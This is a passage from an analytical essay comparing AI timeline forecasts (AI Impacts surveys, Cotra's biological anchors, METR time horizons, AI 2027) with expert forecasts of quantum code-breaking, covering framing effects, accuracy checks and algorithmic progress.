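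Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. The two surveys had 32 tasks in common, and the dates by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing them moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. The difference could mean that a general mood about AI influenced respondents. But ChatGPT was also evidence that one system could do many different things, which matters more for a question about every task than for one about folding laundry.

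Experts surveyed in 2023 gave about the same date as experts had a decade earlier, but for a harder achievement. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median date was between 2040 and 2050 for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

### Two similar events, 69 years apart

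In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for full automation was 69 years later than the one for machine intelligence, and the gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys. These forecasts seem inconsistent. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so full automation should become feasible at most a little later than machine intelligence.

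Grace and her co-authors do not know why. Only the machine-intelligence question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to.

The order of the questions seems a more likely cause. Before dating full automation, respondents had to date the automation of four occupations and then name one that would be among the last to be automated. This draws attention to the hardest cases, which can add decades to a forecast. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked conference attendees when AI could automate different shares of the tasks people do for pay. The median answer was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%.

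Focusing on the hardest cases can add decades to a forecast. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked conference attendees when AI could automate different shares of the tasks people do for pay. The median answer was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%.

The answers about occupations also conflict with the answers about machine intelligence. In 2016, respondents put the automation of AI research between 80 and 124 years away, depending on the region where they had studied. Yet they put machine intelligence only 45 years away, even though it would require machines to be able to do AI research.

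The 2023 survey had a third way of estimating the date. Respondents estimated what share of the progress needed for human-level performance had occurred in their own area of AI while they worked in it. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues extrapolated from those rates and got a median of 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years for machine intelligence than to the 93 years for full automation, which is some reason to trust the earlier date more.

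### Asking for a year or for a probability

The surveys ask every question about dates in two formats. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance that the event will happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with consistent beliefs would describe the same probability curve in either format.

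In the 2023 survey, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Using only one format would have changed the headline date from 2047 to about 2040 or about 2057. Respondents who gave probabilities have predicted later dates in all three surveys. The researchers don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

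This 17-year gap between the two formats is larger than the 13-year revision, but it doesn't explain the revision, because both surveys used both formats. Even the format with the longer forecast gave 34 years, which is less than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

In their quantum survey, Mosca and Piani ask only for probabilities within fixed periods, a format that leads AI researchers to give later forecasts than when they are asked for a year. If quantum researchers react the same way, asking them for a year would produce an earlier forecast even if they had learned nothing new about the hardware.

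### Forecasts checked against results

Nobody can score the forecasts for machine intelligence yet. The 2016 respondents gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, which was the outcome they thought most likely. Their forecasts for specific tasks are more informative.

| Task | Survey | 50% date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2016 | early 2026 | achieved by 2023 |
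| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | almost certainly achieved by 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | achieved in 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | early 2022 | still in the future for respondents in 2023 |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). Whether this meets the survey's condition that AI work without further human input is debatable, but the forecast was far off either way. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance within 27 years would imply only about a 7% chance within the first three.

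About half of all events should arrive before their 50% date, so an early arrival is not in itself a forecasting mistake. Respondents also erred in both directions. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that later respondents had pushed back the dates for 15 of them. The date for truck driving, which the 2016 respondents expected machines to master by 2027, also moved later. Roughly speaking, researchers underestimated AI's progress in language and mathematics and overestimated progress in robotics.

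A 2022 forecasting tournament showed a similar pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments). The answers to 38 of the 172 questions are now known, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. For the actual AI results on three other tests, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given chances of 7% to 20% and experts 21% to 44%.

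All four questions are about the same technology, so one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably accounts for most of the error. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that continued the current trend, or one that assumed no change. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which such rules predict well, so these results don't show that extrapolation would beat forecasters on harder questions.

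### The newer panels

AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024 and summed up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. For many questions, members give a low, a middle and a high estimate. This lets the researchers separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people, and the two account for about half of the total spread each.

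Progress in mathematics has already surprised the panel too. In August and September 2025, the institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The median answer was 60%, and a quarter of the experts said less than 30%. At a constant yearly rate, 60% by 2040 means about 6% in the first year, but OpenAI's solution appeared about a year after the survey.

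In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a very good professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050.

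The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. For the overall chance to be 50%, the conditional chance must be 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The experts gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between those points puts the overall 50% date at about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians of separate answers.

That is ten years later than the date AI researchers gave in 2023, even though the newer definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work, and three more years of fast progress had passed. This is probably because the panel includes many people who don't build AI, and because its members had to predict when their colleagues would agree that such a system exists, which may be some time after it does.

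### Point by point with the quantum survey

| | Mosca and Piani | AI Impacts | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 26 in the latest edition | 2,778 in 2023 | 339 experts |
| Who answers | a shrinking group, many of them regulars | new authors each time | the same people every month |
| Form of answer | one of seven probability ranges | three points on a curve | often a low, middle and high estimate |
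| Main event | a computer that can factor a 2,048-bit number within 24 hours | machines better and cheaper at every task | most panel members agree that AGI exists |
| Recent revision | chance by 2035 up 5 to 9 points | chance by 2047 up about 17 points | expected impact up 0.2 on a ten-level scale |

The quantum survey has a much clearer question. Two experts who disagree about RSA-2048 must disagree about machines or algorithms, whereas two who disagree about machine intelligence may only have different ideas of what "every task" includes. Surveying more people can't fix this ambiguity. Even with 1,714 people answering, the two formats of the machine-intelligence question gave dates 17 years apart. If the 26 quantum researchers are well chosen, their answers may be more useful than those 1,714 because the question is clearer.

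The AI surveys' large samples make changes in opinion easier to measure. The quantum panel's average can rise just because a few people joined or left. AI Impacts can't track individuals, but it asks almost identical questions each time, and with thousands of respondents, chance has little effect on the average. The monthly AI panel does track individuals. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact in both 2025 and 2026, 15% raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

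A survey's results can depend as much on who is asked as on how many people are asked. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that AI surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. A panel of quantum researchers may have the same bias.

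The form of the answers creates a different problem in each survey. Mosca and Piani collect answers as wide ranges, so the average can be given only as an interval such as 28–49%. AI Impacts fits curves to its answers to get an exact year. Respondents who gave probabilities usually answered for at most 50 years ahead, so a date such as 2116 depends partly on the shape the researchers chose for the curve beyond that point.

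### Forecasting or following the news

AI researchers forecast earlier dates after ChatGPT, and quantum researchers gave higher probabilities after Google's Willow chip and Gidney's lower qubit estimate, so the surveys may mostly reflect recent headlines. The framing effects support this, since people whose answers depend so much on a question's wording probably don't hold views firm enough to withstand excitement about a new result. GPT-3, an earlier model of the same general kind as ChatGPT, had been available since 2020, yet between the 2016 and 2022 surveys the 50% date for machine intelligence moved only one year earlier, and the date for full automation moved 26 years later.

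However, forecasters should change their forecasts when they learn something new. If they had overreacted, later results should have pushed their forecasts back, but in AI later results have supported even earlier dates. After the 2023 revision, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem decades before the revised date. In spring 2026, the monthly panel's experts predicted the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, and a new model almost reached it before the survey closed.

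Most experts also change their views little, even after a good deal of news. About three-quarters of the people who rated AI's impact twice stayed within one level of their first answer, and the quantum panel's estimates for 2035 barely changed between 2022 and 2024. At least in AI, experts seem to have updated too slowly.

Quantum experts may not share AI experts' tendency to predict dates that are too late, so it would be risky to move their dates earlier. A code-breaking quantum computer is a large physical machine, and forecasters have expected laundry robots and carbon-capture plants too soon. The attack it would run is closer to mathematics, where results have tended to arrive earlier than forecast. Mosca and Piani could learn more about their panel's accuracy by asking it to predict specific results due before the next edition, such as the error rate of a logical qubit at a stated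 code distance.

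## Estimating the computing power that human-level AI needs

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI model and when somebody could afford it. Her draft report is the closest counterpart in AI forecasting to the resource estimates for breaking RSA. It gave a median date of about 2050, and in 2022 she moved that to about 2040. Similar calculations with newer growth rates give dates around 2030.

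### Six guesses based on biology

Cotra counted a model as transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how to build one, so she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had "trained" it. That question has no single answer, so she used six estimates, called biological anchors, and gave each a weight. The figures below come from Epoch AI's May 2022 guide to her report. An operation is one addition or multiplication.

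| Anchor | What training is assumed to take | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
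| Long horizon | a brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | all computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

The three horizon anchors assume a network that does about as many operations per second of experience as a brain. Cotra used the relationship between size and data in existing models to estimate how many data points such a network needs. She then had to choose an effective horizon length, which is the amount of experience that makes up one data point. It is roughly the time it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months for managing a long project. A horizon a thousand times longer requires roughly a thousand times more computation for training,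 and Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

The other anchors also needed judgement. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm. She adjusted the lifetime anchor upwards because engineered devices are rarely as efficient as natural ones, and because a lower figure would have implied that some training runs at the time had a good chance of being transformative.

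### Turning the requirement into a date

These anchors are estimates of the computing power that human-level AI would need with 2020 methods. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve this requirement every two to three years. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

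After 2025, these trends together give growth of about 2.5-fold a year (1.32 from algorithms, 1.32 from prices and 1.41 from spending). Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and the medium-horizon anchor is 10^11 times larger. At 2.5-fold growth a year, closing that gap would take roughly 28 years from 2020, which gives 2048, close to Cotra's date.

The full model gave an 8% chance of a transformative model being affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

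### The move to 2040

*Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved the median to about 2040. The main reason was that Cotra now thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could help automate everything else. She had previously pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. She also thought models might learn to do AI research from short tasks, which favours the lower anchors. Finally, she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

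One discovery moved Cotra's forecast date for transformative AI later, even though it made training more efficient. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper showed that developers could get better results from the same computation by training smaller models on more data. Cotra had set the model's size by comparison with the brain, so the result meant that a model of that size needed more data than she had thought. A reader objected that a more efficient way to train models could only bring transformative AI closer. The objection seems right unless the brain's size determines how large the model must be.

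Another reader had heard from Jaime Sevilla that newer data suggested algorithms double in efficiency every year, and asked whether Cotra still expected doubling to take 2.5 years. The 2.5-year estimate turned out to be one of the weakest numbers in the report.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

The broadest criticism came from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imaginary dialogue with past and present forecasters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that the arrival date of human-level AI depends on the available computing power, the state of knowledge about AI, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can extrapolate the available computing power but know almost nothing about how much AI needs, and the brain doesn't help them estimate it because AI uses computation in a completely different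 way. He compared using the brain this way to predicting that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because a brain runs on about 20 watts.

Yudkowsky's main historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that matching a brain takes 10^13 operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without producing human-level AI. In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, however, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called this reading of Moravec uncharitable, and another reader pointed to a passage in Moravec's book where he puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. If that was his forecast, the example may end up supporting the method.

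Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, had already defended a more modest use of the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He treats the anchors as a soft upper limit on AI timelines. If training an enormous model would work, then by the time somebody can afford to do it, somebody will probably have done it or found a cheaper way. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knew whether training such a model would work at all. He guessed that scaling up the GPT design would stop helping not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level people would expect of a GPT-4.

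That guess now looks wrong, although newer models also depend on new training methods. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than 2050, but that the existing approach succeeded quickly without having to be replaced. Cotra's decision to base the forecast on computing power therefore looks sound. Carl Shulman had defended it in the comments on the dialogue, arguing that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few.

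Yudkowsky's point about algorithms has held up better. Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress implied that researchers could have matched any AI system of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and about 50 times as much computing power. He thought this was absurd, because the older methods stopped improving long before they reached that level. Similarly, Christiano found that modern chess software could have won the 1995 computer championship with a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, but no realistic amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015. The computing power that a better algorithm saves therefore depends on the level of performance being compared.

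### How fast the requirement has fallen

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which compared six image recognition models. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years for a transformative model, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but could not yet measure progress towards a transformative model.

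Later measurements are much faster. Many of them come from Epoch AI, which Sevilla co-founded after writing the 2020 quantum forecast with Riedel.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu found in 2022 that it halved every nine months, with a 95% range of 4 to 25 months. In 2024, Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that it halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of a sixfold reduction each year, with a range from no progress to fiftyfold. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, though the median of the same data is 16-fold.

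These numbers vary widely because developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, and because benchmarks soon become too easy to measure further progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay reviewing the evidence, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. It also gives a reason to doubt that new algorithms explain all of this. At tenfold a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring a millionfold gain, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Better training data probably accounts for much of the difference.

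Scale may explain much of the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) compares a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older kind of network it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The gain exceeds 20,000-fold when extrapolated to 10^23 operations. Most of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla result. Improvements that work equally well at any scale raised efficiency only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

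The extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so the exact split is doubtful. If the split is roughly right, the requirement fell quickly partly because developers kept training larger models, and it would fall more slowly if they stopped. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes most of the progress to computing power. Among leading models without reasoning training, computation grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold.

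### What the report got right and wrong

Alexander credits Cotra with anticipating the boom in AI spending but attributes most of her error to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was 1.3-fold a year. He puts the actual rate at threefold. She also expected growth in computing power to slow to about 1.9-fold a year after 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training computation for leading language models at fivefold a year. The next table repeats the rough calculation from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor with each number corrected in turn.

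| Requirement falls each year | Computing power grows each year | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32-fold (Cotra) | 1.87-fold (Cotra, after 2025) | 28 | 2048 |
| 3-fold | 1.87-fold | 15 | 2035 |
| 1.32-fold | 5-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 9 | 2029 |

The two corrections matter about equally here. This is slightly unfair to Cotra, because she expected spending to grow faster before 2025, and the slowdown she predicted may still happen. According to the essay on algorithmic progress, AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation.

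Without Cotra's downward adjustment, the 16-month halving time from Hernandez and Brown would have given a date of about 2042. So roughly half of the 13-year error in the second row comes from her adjustment and half from relying on that paper.

The strange-looking anchors affected the forecast less than critics expected. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. Errors in the estimated computing requirement also matter less when growth is fast. A tenfold error moves the date by 2.6 years at Cotra's growth rate but by less than a year at the rate in the last row.

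A more elaborate model has had similar corrections. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers and got about 2030. Faster growth alone moved full automation in the model's standard run from 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining shift came from Crox's estimate that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That estimate is much harder to check than the growth figures.

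Agreement with today's forecasts doesn't show that 2030 is right, because transformative AI has not arrived and the forecasters have seen the same trends. But Cotra's range was clearly too narrow, because it gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn warned in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for inputs such as algorithmic progress.

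### Anchors and attacks compared

Shor's algorithm provably works, so later research that assumes the same hardware can only lower an estimate of the resources needed to break RSA, unless it corrects a mistake. Cotra had no such algorithm for human-level AI, so her anchors could have been too high if engineers found something more efficient than a brain, or too low if a brain-sized network lacked something essential. Her anchors range from 10^28 to 10^41 operations, a factor of ten trillion, whereas Gidney's 2025 attack needs about a twentieth as many qubits as the 2019 one.

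Cryptographers track falling requirements by recalculating what it takes to break RSA-2048, whereas AI researchers can only measure how much less computing power models need to reach abilities that earlier models already had. They then assume that the same savings apply to abilities no model has reached.

Forecasters in both fields underestimated how fast new ideas would reduce the requirement:

| Forecast | Assumed | Measured |
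|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and Riedel, 2020 (RSA) | no fall | halved every 1.4 years, 2019–2025 |
| Cotra, 2020 (AI) | halves every 2–3 years | halved every 8.4 months, 2012–2023 |

Both sets of forecasters had reason to expect computing requirements to fall faster than they assumed. Estimates of the resources needed to break RSA had already been dropping, and Cotra's own source gave a faster pace than the one she used. They studied hardware carefully and gave much less attention to algorithms, probably because hardware trends are easier to measure.

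This doesn't mean forecasters should now assume the fastest measured rates. The RSA requirement has barely changed since May 2025 under Gidney's hardware assumptions. In AI, if most efficiency gains depend on scale, slower growth in computing power would also make the requirement fall more slowly. In that case, Cotra's model would give too early a date even with the right growth rates for the past, because it treats the two as separate trends.

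## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI completes

Cotra had to guess how much computing power human-level AI would need. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, avoids that guess by measuring what models can do and extending the trend. It measures each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months.

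### From timed tasks to a trend

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Each AI model tries the same tasks several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

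Models tend to do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve) to each model's results. The formula that METR (2026) gives for this curve amounts to:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are the values that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is the time horizon. β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with an h of 10 hours and a β of 0.6 has a 50% chance of completing a 10-hour task, an 80% chance for a 1-hour task and a 20% chance for a 100-hour task.

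The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, so a model's chance on any one task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

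METR then plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a trend with a constant doubling time. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, this exponential trend fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

### Checking the first forecast

The best model in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, according to *How to game the METR plot*. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, but may have doubled every four months in 2024. If the slower trend continued, the horizon would reach 167 hours, or one working month, in about 2030.

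*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows what different doubling times imply for a horizon that starts at one hour in March 2025.

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Reaches 167 hours |
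|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours | mid-2029 |
| 4 months | 32 hours | late summer 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 47 hours | mid-2027 |

A doubling every seven months would have given about a quarter of the measured 27 hours. Task length grew from one hour to 27 in 20 months, doubling every 4.2 months, so the faster trend of 2024 was more accurate.

The comparison is rough because 27 hours on the new tasks may not equal 27 hours on the old ones. The older set had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR had warned that results above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. But Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored about 12 hours on the older set in early 2026, a level the seven-month trend would not reach until spring 2027.

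In a January 2026 post on the limits of the method, one of METR's main researchers still thought the long-run trend and the 2030 date had held up well (METR, 2026). But the researcher also reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

Cotra, who now works at METR, made a more successful forecast that month. The best horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She forecast 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 60% chance that the horizon would be between 15 and 40 hours. By March the Opus 4.6 result had convinced her that this was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November result of 27 hours is close to her original forecast of 24 hours, although it was again measured on different tasks.

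Another forecast from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of computing power. The November measurement shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

### Too few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* objects that people were drawing large conclusions about AI from only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, so its estimated horizon of 59 minutes seems too short. The estimate was low because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down.

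METR found similar oddities in its own checks. When it counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which extended it further into the long tasks. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut the horizon to about seven hours, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of them.

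These problems affect a single model's horizon much more than the trend. If every horizon were double its true value, correcting the error would delay any forecast by one doubling time, or 3.6 months at the latest rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

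An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope. METR had only estimated the lengths of most of the longer tasks in the older set, since no one had completed them under timed conditions. If METR overestimated those lengths, some of the apparent acceleration in 2025 came from the estimates.

Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could have made earlier progress look too fast, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the best model was already past 30 minutes.

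### The 50% standard

Few employers would give important work to someone who fails half the time. At 80% success, GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes, according to a post in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. METR answers that the 80% horizon is growing about as fast as the 50% horizon, but lags behind it. The gap for GPT-5 was about 2.5 doublings, which is nine months at the latest doubling rate or 17 months at the original one.

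Nobody knows whether this also applies to the 98% or 99% reliability that some jobs need. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, more than the whole older set contained.

### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

Software can score every task in the original set automatically, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Developers can train a model directly on similar problems, so its results on the set may overstate how well it does ordinary work. Epoch AI likewise found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics.

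METR added some open-ended tasks in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though the newest models' designs were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its capability index, real tasks from its staff, and none of the models met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

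METR replies that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, though from different levels. Horizons for tasks that involve reading a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. If such a gap stays constant, it makes the predicted date later without changing the growth rate.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and argues that the gap between them is widening. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of 18 months at the latest doubling time, or about three years at the original one. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period,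 and staff may give harder work to better models. If the slower growth continues, though, METR's trend will be a poor guide to when AI can do most jobs.

### The AI 2027 timelines

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027. They rely heavily on time horizons, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes them calling METR's benchmark the best available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

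Their curve is steeper than exponential because they assume that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The argument for this is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. If each takes only 5% less time, the total is 80 months. After five doublings, the two curves are less than two months apart, too close to distinguish with METR's data, but they reach infinity more than three years apart.

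The curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but early results were below it. When GPT-5 came out that August with a horizon of 25 minutes, commenters on tdo's post called this strong evidence against the forecasting model. Opus 4.6 reached only a little over an hour in early 2026. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now told people "around 2030". He added that the group's own timelines had been later than 2027 even when they published the scenario.

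The group has since built a more elaborate model, but it is just as sensitive. According to METR, changing the setting for how difficulty grows with each doubling can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

By late 2026 Kokotajlo had moved back towards his original date. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and gives more than a 50% chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029. His date moved a few years later and then a few years earlier in about a year and a half. The curve is so sensitive that a few new models can justify revisions of that size, so no single date from it deserves much confidence.

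Events may now be ahead of the scenario in research speed but behind it in task length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that AI is speeding up research several months earlier than in the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times those inside OpenAI and Google. If both are right, AI can speed up research a good deal without being able to do very long tasks alone, and the length of those tasks matters less to the forecast than its authors assumed.

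### AI that speeds up AI research

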